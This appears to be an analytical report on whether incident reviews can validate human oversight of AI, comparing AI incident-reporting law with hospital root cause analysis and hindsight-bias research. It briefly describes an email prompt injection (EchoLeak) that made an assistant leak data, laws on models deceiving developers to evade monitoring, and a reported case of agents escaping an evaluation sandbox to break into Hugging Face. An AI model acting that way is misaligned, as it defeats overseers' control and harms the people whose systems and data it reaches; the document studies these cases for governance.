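# Can Incident Reviews Validate Human Oversight of AI Systems?

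## What incident reviews do, and what validating human oversight would require

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people checking, correcting, approving or stopping what an AI system does, during training or use. Much of it consists of small, quick judgments.

Some of these judgments happen in training. A developer shows a paid rater one question and two answers from a model, and the rater picks the better answer. For example, the question might be whether two common medicines are safe to take together. One answer is warm and confident and says yes, while the other bluntly warns that the two interact. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to build a reward signal, a score that determines which outputs the model is trained to produce more often. Comparisons like this one, ratings, and users' thumbs up or down are all called human feedback.

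People make other judgments while an AI system is in use. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands and operating other software, might ask an engineer for permission to change the access settings on a company's storage folder. The engineer reads the request and clicks "approve" or "reject".

The rater and the engineer can both be wrong. When a mistake leads to visible trouble, the organisation may hold an incident review, which is an organised inquiry into what happened, why, and what to change. It is harder than it seems to judge whether diligent reviews are good evidence that a company's checking can be trusted, even though they make it look that way.

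### The steps of a review

Hospitals, software firms and AI developers use different names for their incident reviews, but all follow much the same sequence, which starts with a trigger. Suppose the engineer approved the change to the storage folder, and it made the folder readable by anyone on the internet. Three weeks later, a customer finds their own records through a search engine and complains. Someone at the company decides the complaint is serious enough to investigate.

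The reviewers then build a timeline of when the agent sent the request, when the engineer approved it, when a stranger first opened the folder, and when the company found out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main frameworks for reporting AI incidents and found a timeline in every one, though some details were unclear. For example, the European Commission's template has separate fields for the start date, the end date and the date of detection, but it doesn't define "end", which could mean the day engineers repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

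After establishing the timeline, reviewers look for causes, and the frameworks differ considerably in how deeply they cover them. The Commission's initial form has room for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves root causes to a final report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, offers predefined categories, including overreliance and human error. For the storage folder, "human error" would be accurate but nearly useless. A better review would find out why the request looked harmless, how many other requests the engineer had approved that day, and whether the agent's summary mentioned public access. The last steps are to act on the findings, perhaps by adding a warning to any request that opens a folder to outsiders, and to report to managers, customers, a regulator or the public.

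How far reviewers get depends on what records exist. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what someone investigating an agent needs, under three headings:

- **Activity logs.** These hold the prompts, the web pages and other outside material the agent took in, its visible reasoning (the step-by-step text a model writes before acting), its actions, and the time of each.
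- **System documentation and access.** Investigators need the exact model version and a log of changes, including the training data and feedback behind each update. In severe cases they may need access to the model itself, so that they can reconstruct the event.
- **Tool information.** This covers which software the agent could use, how it gained access, what state the software was in, and what errors came up.

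Public accounts seldom contain any of this. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make it reveal confidential data. Outsiders could tell that the filters had failed, but not whether the underlying model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two faults need different fixes. Logs also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. If an approval turns out badly after three months, the logs needed to investigate it may no longer exist.

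The list has a gap on human oversight, because the records Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep are nearly all records of the agent. They don't include what the engineer saw on the screen, or for how long. Ezell and colleagues do count human feedback among the possible causes of an incident: users may reward agreeable answers over correct ones, and feedback that rewards refusals can teach a model to refuse too much. They also point out that fuller information could show whether the instructions given to raters had biased the feedback, which public databases cannot show. Sidhu and colleagues come a little closer to covering oversight, since they would also preserve an organisation's oversight structures and its "approval or escalation pathways". A pathway identifies the person who was supposed to approve a request, but it doesn't show how well that person judges requests.

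### What it would take to validate an overseer

Validating human oversight means showing with evidence that its error rates are low enough for a stated use. Certifying it means vouching for this to others, such as a regulator or a customer.

Two error rates matter. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that an overseer passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that an overseer rejects. Neither means much alone, because an overseer who rejects every output has a miss rate of zero but also rejects every good output.

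The acceptable miss rate depends on the use. An overseer who misses 4% of bad outputs might be fine for draft emails. If agents make a million requests and 1% of them are dangerous, the same overseer lets through 400 dangerous actions.

The denominators of both rates are hard to establish. To calculate a miss rate, someone has to know the total number of bad outputs, including those that the overseer passed and nobody complained about. That requires a way of telling good outputs from bad that is better than the overseer's own judgment. An incident review starts with a failure that has already come to light and works backwards, so it does not produce this total.

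Incident records are even less useful for measuring false alarms. They contain almost nothing about false alarm rates, because a good action or answer that is wrongly rejected almost never becomes an incident. If the engineer had rejected a safe change, the agent would have tried something else or the job would have taken an hour longer, and nobody would have complained or drawn up a timeline. If the rater prefers the warm, wrong answer about the medicines, no customer sees the blunt, correct one, and the model becomes slightly less likely to produce answers like it.

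There is a partial exception when enough raters lean the same way. The model's behaviour may then shift until users notice, and that may well lead to a review. But the incident under review is the finished model's behaviour, and reviewers have to work out which of the thousands of individual judgments behind it mattered, if any did. Most of those judgments look unremarkable on their own.

### The argument from reviews to oversight

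A developer that reviews its incidents and fixes the problems it finds may naturally infer that its oversight works, though few would put it so bluntly. That inference depends on assumptions that should be made explicit.

1. Oversight failures surface as incidents.
2. The review finds their true causes.
3. The fixes work.
4. What the organisation learns from reviewed cases holds for the cases nobody reviewed.

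If all four premises are true, the developer's position is well supported. Failures are discovered, the organisation understands them, the repairs last, and the lessons apply to everything nobody examined.

Each premise can fail even if the others hold. The folder may stay open for a year without anyone finding it, so there is no incident to review. The reviewers may settle on the wrong cause, because the logs are gone or because knowing the outcome makes the danger look obvious to them. A new warning may work for two weeks, until engineers get used to clicking through it. A lesson about storage folders may not help when the next bad request involves a payment.

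The first and last premises are more closely related than they appear. If only a few failures surfaced, but chance alone decided which, the reviewed cases would be a fair sample. An organisation could learn from them what sorts of mistakes its overseers make, though not how many. But chance is unlikely to be the only factor. A crude mistake that breaks something immediately will come to light sooner than a subtle one that leaves a plausible wrong figure in a report. If so, the reviewed cases are skewed towards obvious mistakes and are a poor guide to the rest.

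Sidhu and colleagues give the main goal of incident analysis as preventing future incidents, so defenders of incident reviews can fairly reply that nobody designed them as measuring instruments. A hospital or a software firm can become much safer through reviews that never produce an error rate. But becoming safer does not show that its overseers are reliable enough for a particular use, which is what a regulator or a customer wants certified.

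### Ten incidents, two overseers

A small calculation shows how much hangs on the first premise. Call the share of an overseer's misses that ever become known as incidents the surfacing rate. The expected number of incidents is then

incidents = bad outputs × miss rate × surfacing rate.

Take two overseers who each check 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are bad. The figures are invented.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
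|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 500 | 500 |
| Missed | 200 | 20 |
| Caught | 300 (60%) | 480 (96%) |
| Surfacing rate | 5% | 50% |
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |

Two overseers can each have ten recorded incidents even if overseer A misses 200 bad outputs and overseer B misses 20. This could easily happen if B approves changes to a website, where customers notice faults within minutes, while A approves research summaries that few people check. A manager who compared their incident counts would rate them equal. Even excellent reviews of A's ten incidents would not correct this mistake, because they would not cover A's other 190 misses.

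Trends in incident counts are no more reliable than totals as a measure of A's judgment. If A's employer installs better monitoring and the surfacing rate rises from 5% to 20%, A's incidents rise from ten to forty even though A's judgment has not changed. A fall from ten incidents to five could mean that A has become twice as careful, or that customers have become half as likely to complain.

If the company adds the catches to the record, the two overseers still look alike, and both now look excellent. A caught 300 bad outputs and ten more came to light later, so A caught 97% of the 310 known bad outputs. B caught 480 of 490 known bad outputs, or 98%.

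Researchers who study medical tests call this problem partial verification bias. After a cancer scan, doctors take a biopsy to confirm the result for most of the patients who test positive but very few who test negative. Most of the cancers that the scan missed therefore stay out of the data, and the scan appears to catch a larger share of cancers than it does. Researchers can correct this by also verifying some of the negatives, chosen in a way that lets them adjust for the selection. In human oversight, the negatives are the outputs that the overseer passed.

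There is little evidence on surfacing rates for AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so automated monitors alone would have missed many of them. But the analysis covered only incidents that somebody had noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many went unnoticed. The evidence is better for hospitals, where researchers have compared staff reports with independent searches of patients' records.

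### When there are no incidents

Even a spotless record only puts an upper limit on how often failures occur. The "rule of three" is a rule of thumb for this limit: if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below about 3/*n*. This follows because an event with probability *p* has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of never occurring in *n* trials. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*.

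So 10,000 outputs without an incident put an upper bound of 0.03%, or three in 10,000, on the incident rate. To bound the number of misses instead, we divide by the surfacing rate. At a surfacing rate of 5%, three incidents correspond to 60 misses, so up to 60 of the 500 bad outputs may have been missed, a miss rate of 12%. A direct check gives the same result. If 60 bad outputs were missed and each had a 95% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them stayed hidden is 0.95^60, or a little under 5%.

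A clean record is weaker evidence when the surfacing rate is lower. At 1%, the bound rises to 300 misses. At 0.6%, it reaches 500, the total number of bad outputs. At that rate, an engineer who approved all 10,000 requests without reading them would have about a one in twenty chance of a clean record. If nobody knows the surfacing rate, a clean record puts no bound on the miss rate.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule assumes independent trials and a single model's outputs are not independent. If the model repeatedly misbehaves in a way its overseers cannot recognise, they may miss every instance for the same reason.

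The surfacing rate cannot be calculated from the incident record, because the record contains only what surfaced. Measuring the rate requires auditing a random sample of the outputs that overseers passed, or planting known errors in their work and counting how many they catch.

### What the law counts as an incident

A failure surfaces only if someone notices it and decides that it is an incident. Laws have begun to specify part of what counts as an incident for AI companies.

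The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. This includes harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident an AI hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts cases of "near harm" as well as actual harm.

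The difference matters for near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a colleague notices the open storage folder after an hour and closes it before any outsider finds it. Under the OECD's definition, this is a hazard rather than an incident. But the engineer's judgment was just as bad as if strangers had read the files, so the near miss is equally useful evidence of how well the engineer checks requests. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

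The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a "serious incident" by the harm it causes, which excludes near misses. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

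The start date of that duty is somewhat unclear. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what requirements they must meet. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses on the Act's list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement does not mention Article 73. But a duty to report on high-risk systems has little practical effect until the rules on what is high-risk apply, and the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the final vote, counted incident reporting among the delayed obligations.

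Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The article has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

California took a somewhat different route with *California SB 53* (2025), which requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside a test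 designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect at the start of 2027.

The deception category is the closest any of these laws comes to treating a failure of oversight as an incident in its own right. It may cover a model that deceives its overseers, but when an engineer approves a dangerous request that the agent described honestly, that counts as an incident only if serious harm follows.

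An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under the Californian definition. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. That left the deception category, but it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely used every means available, and harder still to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reached the same conclusion without qualification. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If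 We’re Lucky*, held that the break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act, though future ones may not be.

Arnold and Llerena also criticize California's approach for making deception a condition of reporting, and their criticism seems right. Often only an investigation can establish whether a model deceived its developer, so such a law requires the developer to know the answer before anyone outside has grounds to ask. The report would add little anyway. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it has no field for who was supervising the model or what that person approved.

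These laws set a minimum, and companies can go beyond it. OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face break-in voluntarily, and developers can review near misses that no statute covers. But above the legal minimum, the developer whose oversight is in question decides which events deserve a review.

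## Root cause analysis in hospitals

At a large hospital, a surgical team led by an experienced eye surgeon put the wrong artificial lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. Staff soon noticed the mistake, took the patient back to the operating room and safely redid the operation. The hospital held a root cause analysis, the standard form of incident review in medicine, which uses structured methods to trace an incident to its underlying causes. The investigators found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the room and an assistant had brought another, which was the wrong one. They attributed the incident to the extra lens and to a failure of the double check. The hospital's action plan included a new protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation, and a poster about the importance of double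 checks.

A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens into a different patient, and this time the surgeon had picked the lens.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, use this real case to show how a hospital can review an incident and still fail to learn from it. The safeguard that failed was a form of human oversight, since one person had the job of catching another's mistake. The remedy was largely more of the same. As Peerally and colleagues summarise the plan, it did nothing to keep a second lens out of the room, even though the investigators had named that as a cause. (Keeping it out might have prevented the first mistake, though perhaps not the second.)

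The plan, as summarised, also did not include a test of the double check. A poster may be a reasonable response if staff who double-check lenses miss one wrong lens in a thousand, but the hospital needs a different safeguard if they miss one in three. The investigators could not tell which was true because they were looking at a single miss.

### How a root cause analysis works

Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required it after the most serious events. Once a hospital classifies an event as a serious incident, it assembles a team of clinicians and risk managers. When Peerally and colleagues wrote, the team's deadline was 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US. The team reconstructs what happened, often as a timeline, from patient records, staff rotas, interviews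 and written statements.

The team then looks for causes. One popular technique is the "five whys", which comes from Toyota's factories. Investigators ask why the problem occurred, then ask why of each answer until they reach the fifth, which they treat as the root cause. Finally, the team writes an action plan.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes how root cause analysis worked at a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State. A typical team had six to eight members, including a leader from the hospital's quality office and senior doctors and nurses from each department involved. They met once or twice, usually interviewed the people concerned, and finalized the report by email and phone. Each team also chose one of four verdicts: care met the standard and needed no action, care met the standard but could improve, care fell short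 because of systems, or care fell short because of an individual.

In theory, a root cause analysis goes beyond identifying who made a mistake. The Department of Health in Victoria, Australia, tells investigators to identify a contributing condition for every human error and, if someone departed from a procedure, to say what led to the departure. Investigators who find that a double check failed should therefore ask why. The second person might have trusted the first, for example, or both might have read from the same wrong form.

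### How investigators settle on a cause

Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with the way hospitals use root cause analysis. The first is its name, which suggests that an incident has one root cause, or at most a few. Timelines and the five whys add to this problem by encouraging investigators to tell a simple story in which one thing leads to the next.

*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) shows how much a single chain of causes can leave out. In its example, a nurse gives a patient medicine meant for someone else because nobody checked the patient's wristband. Nobody checked it because it was missing, and it was missing because the printer was broken. The printer broke because a label jammed, and the label jammed because the printer was badly designed. This analysis points towards buying a better printer.

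A second team investigating the same incident could start by asking why two patients with similar names were sharing a room. Staff couldn't move them because there were too few nurses. Many nurses had caught norovirus because staff had neglected infection control, and they had neglected it because the ward had a culture of "just get the job done". This team would try to change the culture. Both teams' explanations are correct, and neither team would have reason to think it had missed something.

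Card's full diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. A team using the five whys would find one of these, or two at best, less than 3% of the possible targets for improvement. Card concludes that hospitals should stop using the technique for root cause analysis.

The 3% comes from a worked example, so it doesn't measure how much real investigations miss. It also counts every cause equally, though some matter far more than others. Card points out that if nurses physically could not give a medicine without checking the wristband, most of the other causes would no longer matter for preventing a repeat. But the example does show that a team can follow the method properly and still not examine the human check. One of Card's variants starts from the missing wristband and never covers why nobody checked it, yet a new printer will not help much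 if nurses routinely skip the check. Even when a patient has a wristband, a nurse may skip the check because, for example, they don't want to wake the patient or have stopped trusting wristbands that are so often wrong.

Investigators may also have reasons to stop early. Peerally and colleagues describe teams that settle on "a cause of mutual convenience", leaving out causes that the hospital cannot or does not want to address. Deadlines encourage this, since a team under pressure can start to treat the finished report as the goal. Hindsight bias does too, because investigators already know the outcome. Reports may also omit some things people said during the investigation, to protect working relationships or avoid offending senior staff.

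Hospital investigators are in a position that makes these pressures harder to resist. Aviation has professional accident investigators, but hospitals usually rely on local teams, whose members often have little training in interviewing or human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and their surroundings. These team members must also keep working with the people they investigate.

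*Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) describes a kidney transplant during which an anaesthetist gave 30,000 units of the blood thinner heparin instead of 3,000. The patient survived but lost the new kidney. The transplant surgeon, who was influential at the hospital, complained angrily about incompetence. The patient safety officer tried to look at wider causes, but everyone involved seemed to have already decided that the anaesthetist was to blame. The review's conclusions covered only the anaesthetist. The hospital dismissed the anaesthetist and made no changes to prevent another tenfold overdose.

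Peerally and colleagues also think that hospitals are confused about blame. Managers tell staff that reviews are about learning, while disciplinary hearings and lawsuits continue. Staff who know this may be less willing to describe what they did. Losing their account is a serious problem when a check has failed, because often only the person who made the check knows how carefully they looked.

### What the reviews recommend

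Safety engineers generally rank fixes by how little they depend on people being careful. The best fix removes the hazard by design, the next best puts a physical barrier in front of it, and the weakest warns people about it. Training and reminders rank near the bottom.

Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 root cause analyses the New York hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. The teams proposed solutions in only 106 of them. The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2%). The total number of proposed solutions is given as 731 in the paper's abstract but 499 in its results section, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the examples make the pattern clear enough.

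In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, which operating room staff count sponges to prevent. The investigators wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", named human error as a factor, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. Their review of one failure of this human check could not show that the policy was effective, though it did not show that the policy was bad.

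Another case from the same hospital shows how a second safeguard can fail. Staff found that their sponge count was wrong and correctly ordered an X-ray, but the image did not cover the whole abdomen, and the sponge stayed in the patient. The investigators proposed that the surgeon and the radiologist agree on the area to image. This was better than a reminder because it addressed a specific gap between two checks.

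Surgical teams at the hospital kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although investigators analysed each case. Kellogg and colleagues suspect that poor solutions were to blame, but their data can't establish this. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and with no comparison hospital, nobody can tell how many objects its teams would have left behind without the reviews. Kellogg and colleagues also note that no trial had tested whether root cause analysis, or the solutions it produces, works.

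A larger Australian study had similar results. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious events in Victoria's public health system from 2010 to 2015. An expert graded the 1,137 recommendations using criteria from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and rated only 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. The investigators made no strong recommendation in 165 of the reviews (72%).

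These grades classify each recommendation by type of action. Nobody measured whether the actions worked. Peerally and Dixon-Woods say that the ranking of fixes, which came from other industries, has never been properly evaluated in health care. Removing a hazard plausibly works better than putting up a poster, and evidence from other industries supports this, but the 8% is not the share of recommendations that succeeded.

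Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of recommended actions, and say that there are few incentives to follow up. If strong recommendations in Victoria were implemented at these rates, only about 4% to 6% of all recommendations there would have been both strong and implemented. The true figure could well be lower, because holding a training session is easier than redesigning equipment.

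The remaining problems on Peerally and colleagues' list concern what happens to the lessons from an analysis. Staff who report an incident often never hear what came of it. Hospitals analyse incidents one at a time and seldom share the results, so each hospital may have to learn the same lesson separately. The US has a national programme meant to help with this, in which Patient Safety Organizations collect and analyse reports from many hospitals, but *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), concluded that it had fallen short. Some causes are also outside a hospital's control, such as a badly designed wristband printer, which the hospital can replace but only the manufacturer can redesign.

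### How much harm comes to light

All of this concerns incidents that someone noticed and investigated. To find out how many go unnoticed or uninvestigated, researchers have to look for harm without relying on staff to report it.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Coders and nurses screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors reviewed the flagged cases and identified 302 harm events. The inspector general's office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded these events. The replies covered 293 events at 189 hospitals, all of which had such systems.

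The hospitals had recorded 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. They investigated 28 of those and changed a policy after five.

Serious events were missing too. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

Administrators at the hospitals thought that staff had not seen most of the unreported events as something to report. Often there was no visible error, or the harm was a known side effect. The events that staff reported were also far from a random selection. They reported every fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and looks like an accident, while an infection develops over days and may look like bad luck. Some administrators worried that this pattern was steering safety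 work towards harms that are easy to see.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) found an even larger gap at three hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The study compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients: the hospitals' own voluntary reports, an automated search of discharge codes, and the Global Trigger Tool. With the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers look through a patient's chart for clues, such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and investigate each clue to see whether the patient came to harm. A doctor then confirms the findings.

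The three methods found 393 harm events: 354 through the trigger tool, 35 through the automated search, and four, or about 1%, through voluntary reports. According to a breakdown by severity in American Medical News (2011), the trigger tool found four deaths and voluntary reports found none. At one of the hospitals, a separate team also reviewed everything known about the patients. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had been harmed according to that review, and voluntary reports identified none. The 1% figure for all three hospitals may be unusually low. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review in which voluntary reports found about 4% of what trigger-based reviews found.

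The inspector general's office repeated its exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The capture rate was higher than in 2012, but the improvement may come partly or wholly from a broader definition. This time the office counted an event as captured if it appeared in an incident report or in any other surveillance system. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, medical record review had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40%.

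| | Classen and colleagues | HHS OIG, 2012 | HHS OIG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged | October 2004 | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Hospitals | 3 | 189 | 154 |
| Harm events | 393 | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as captured | Voluntary reports | Incident reporting systems | Incident reports and other surveillance |
| Captured | 4 (1%) | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Unclear | – | – | 16% |

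Hospitals in the later study were again no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. For 48 of the 94 captured events, the inspectors had enough information to tell what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48, and 11 of the investigations led to improvements.

None of these percentages is exactly a surfacing rate for failed human checks, because some harm occurs even when everyone does their job well, and many failed checks harm nobody. Staff seem more willing to report events in which they can see an error, which would raise the surfacing rate for harmful failed checks above these figures. Failed checks that harm nobody would probably lower the overall rate. Record review can also miss harm that nobody wrote down. But the studies show that an organisation can rely heavily on a reporting system and still be unaware of most of what it is meant to record.

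The organisations that accredit hospitals did little to correct this. The three national bodies that accredit American hospitals told the inspectors for the 2012 report that they concentrated on how a hospital used its information about harm, and examined how it collected the information only if they came across evidence of a problem. Of the 189 hospitals in the study, 98% had qualified for Medicare through accreditation. A hospital that knew about only one in seven events could therefore still satisfy its accreditor by responding well to those.

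In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that the agency in charge of Medicare have its inspectors prioritise the rule requiring hospitals to track and analyse harm. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG has listed the recommendation as "Closed Unimplemented" since November 2025.

### The case for the method, and two reforms

Peerally and colleagues call root cause analysis "a promising approach" that has not delivered what it should, and they want hospitals to keep using it. Most of their proposals aim to improve it through professional investigators, a larger role for patients and families, analysis of many incidents together, and monitoring of whether fixes work. They also want hospitals to look for hazards before anyone is hurt.

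Some practitioners are more enthusiastic. In *How root cause analysis can improve patient safety*, Wachter (2010) called a much more intensive programme of reviews the most important change UCSF Medical Center had made in its safety work. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, replying to the critics of 2017, called root cause analysis probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture, and urged hospitals to use it on near misses too. Hospital administrators in the 2012 study said they valued staff reports because the people involved could explain the circumstances in ways other sources could not.

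This testimony comes from administrators who run such programmes, and it doesn't show that harm fell. But they make a good point. A chart reviewer can count infections without learning that the night shift has run out of the right dressings, which a nurse who was there might mention. Reviews can be very useful for finding out how a check went wrong, even if they don't help measure how often that happens.

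In the US, the main reform came in 2015, when the National Patient Safety Foundation published RCA2. The second "A" stands for "actions", and under the guidance teams should choose stronger fixes using a ranking like the one safety engineers use. This addresses the weakness that Kellogg and colleagues and Hibbert and colleagues documented, although the ranking is largely untested in hospitals. The 2025 follow-up by HHS OIG covered patients discharged three years after RCA2 was published, and the improvements that hospitals reported still included staff training and closer monitoring. This is only weak evidence about RCA2, because the hospitals in the sample may not have adopted it.

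England made a larger change. Its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), launched in 2022, replaced the Serious Incident Framework and is now a contractual requirement for National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. Investigators are expected to look at how equipment, tasks, surroundings and the organisation interact, and to involve patients, families and staff. Hospitals also have more freedom to decide which incidents need a full investigation.

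The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates safety problems across the NHS and trains hospital investigators. Its October 2025 assessment, *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, reports that staff welcomed the move away from blaming individuals, but many had learned the language of the new approach without being able to apply it. Some investigation reports were excellent, while others described what had happened with little explanation of why. Investigators short of time still relied on written statements instead of talking to people. By July 2025, 21,952 staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 (30%) had finished it. For most of them, it was the only training they had received in this kind of investigation.

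HSSIB based these findings on interviews with its own investigators and teachers, so they are second-hand impressions from an organisation that also promotes better training. They can't show whether patients are safer. A separate national evaluation, the RESPONSE study, was due to run from May 2022 to May 2026, according to the law firm Weightmans. Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) is a formative evaluation of the framework in doctors' surgeries, meant to improve the programme while it develops.

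### How far the four premises hold

The hospital evidence is most damaging to the premise that oversight failures surface as incidents. If a hospital has ten reported harm events, the actual number would be about 70 at the 2012 capture rate and nearly 1,000 at the rate Classen and colleagues found. Even if every unclear case in the 2025 study were counted as captured, the rate would be 51% and the actual number about 20. A hospital that has only its ten reports cannot tell which of these estimates is closest to the truth.

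AI developers may be no better than hospitals at detecting mistakes. Harmed patients usually have nurses nearby, and researchers can search their charts afterwards, but a rater's mistake may cause no visible harm. Developers with good logs could audit past judgments, but they could do that without waiting for an incident.

The assumption that lessons from reviewed cases apply to unreviewed ones also looks weak, though there is less evidence on this point. A hospital that learned only from its incident reports would know very little about catheter infections, even if it knew a lot about falls.

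The evidence against the premise that fixes work is substantial but harder to quantify. Between 30% and 55% of planned actions never happen, and many of the rest are types that safety engineers consider weak. Weak fixes may still help a little, though, and without trials nobody knows how much harm the reviews have prevented.

The premise that reviews find the true causes is the hardest to assess. The heparin case shows that an investigation can go badly wrong, and Card's example shows how two sound investigations could reach different answers. Neither shows how often investigators are wrong. To measure that, researchers would have to give reviewers cases whose causes are already known, or give different reviewers the same facts with different outcomes.

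## Experiments on judging decisions after the outcome is known

Since the 1970s, psychologists have given people the same facts with different outcomes and compared their judgments. They have found two easily confused biases that can make a decision look worse after it has led to harm.

Suppose an AI agent asks an engineer for permission to delete a batch of old backup files. The agent writes in its summary that newer copies exist. The engineer checks a few files, finds the copies and approves the deletion. A week later a customer's data turns out to be corrupted, and the only good copy was in the deleted batch. Suppose also that summaries like this one are wrong about once in 200 requests.

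A reviewer with hindsight bias overestimates how foreseeable the loss was, and might think a sensible engineer would have put the risk at one in ten. A reviewer with outcome bias may estimate the risk correctly and agree that one in 200 was acceptable for files of this kind, but still rate the approval as poor because a customer lost data. The same reviewer can easily have both biases.

### How knowing the ending changes the story

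Fischhoff reported the classic experiments on hindsight in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account gave reasons why either side might win. One group read only this account, while four other groups also read a final sentence that told each group a different outcome. All five groups then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

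| Ending | Estimate from students who read no ending | Estimate from students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Only the British victory had actually happened, but students rated whichever ending they had read as more likely. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, being told an ending raised the estimate of its likelihood, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

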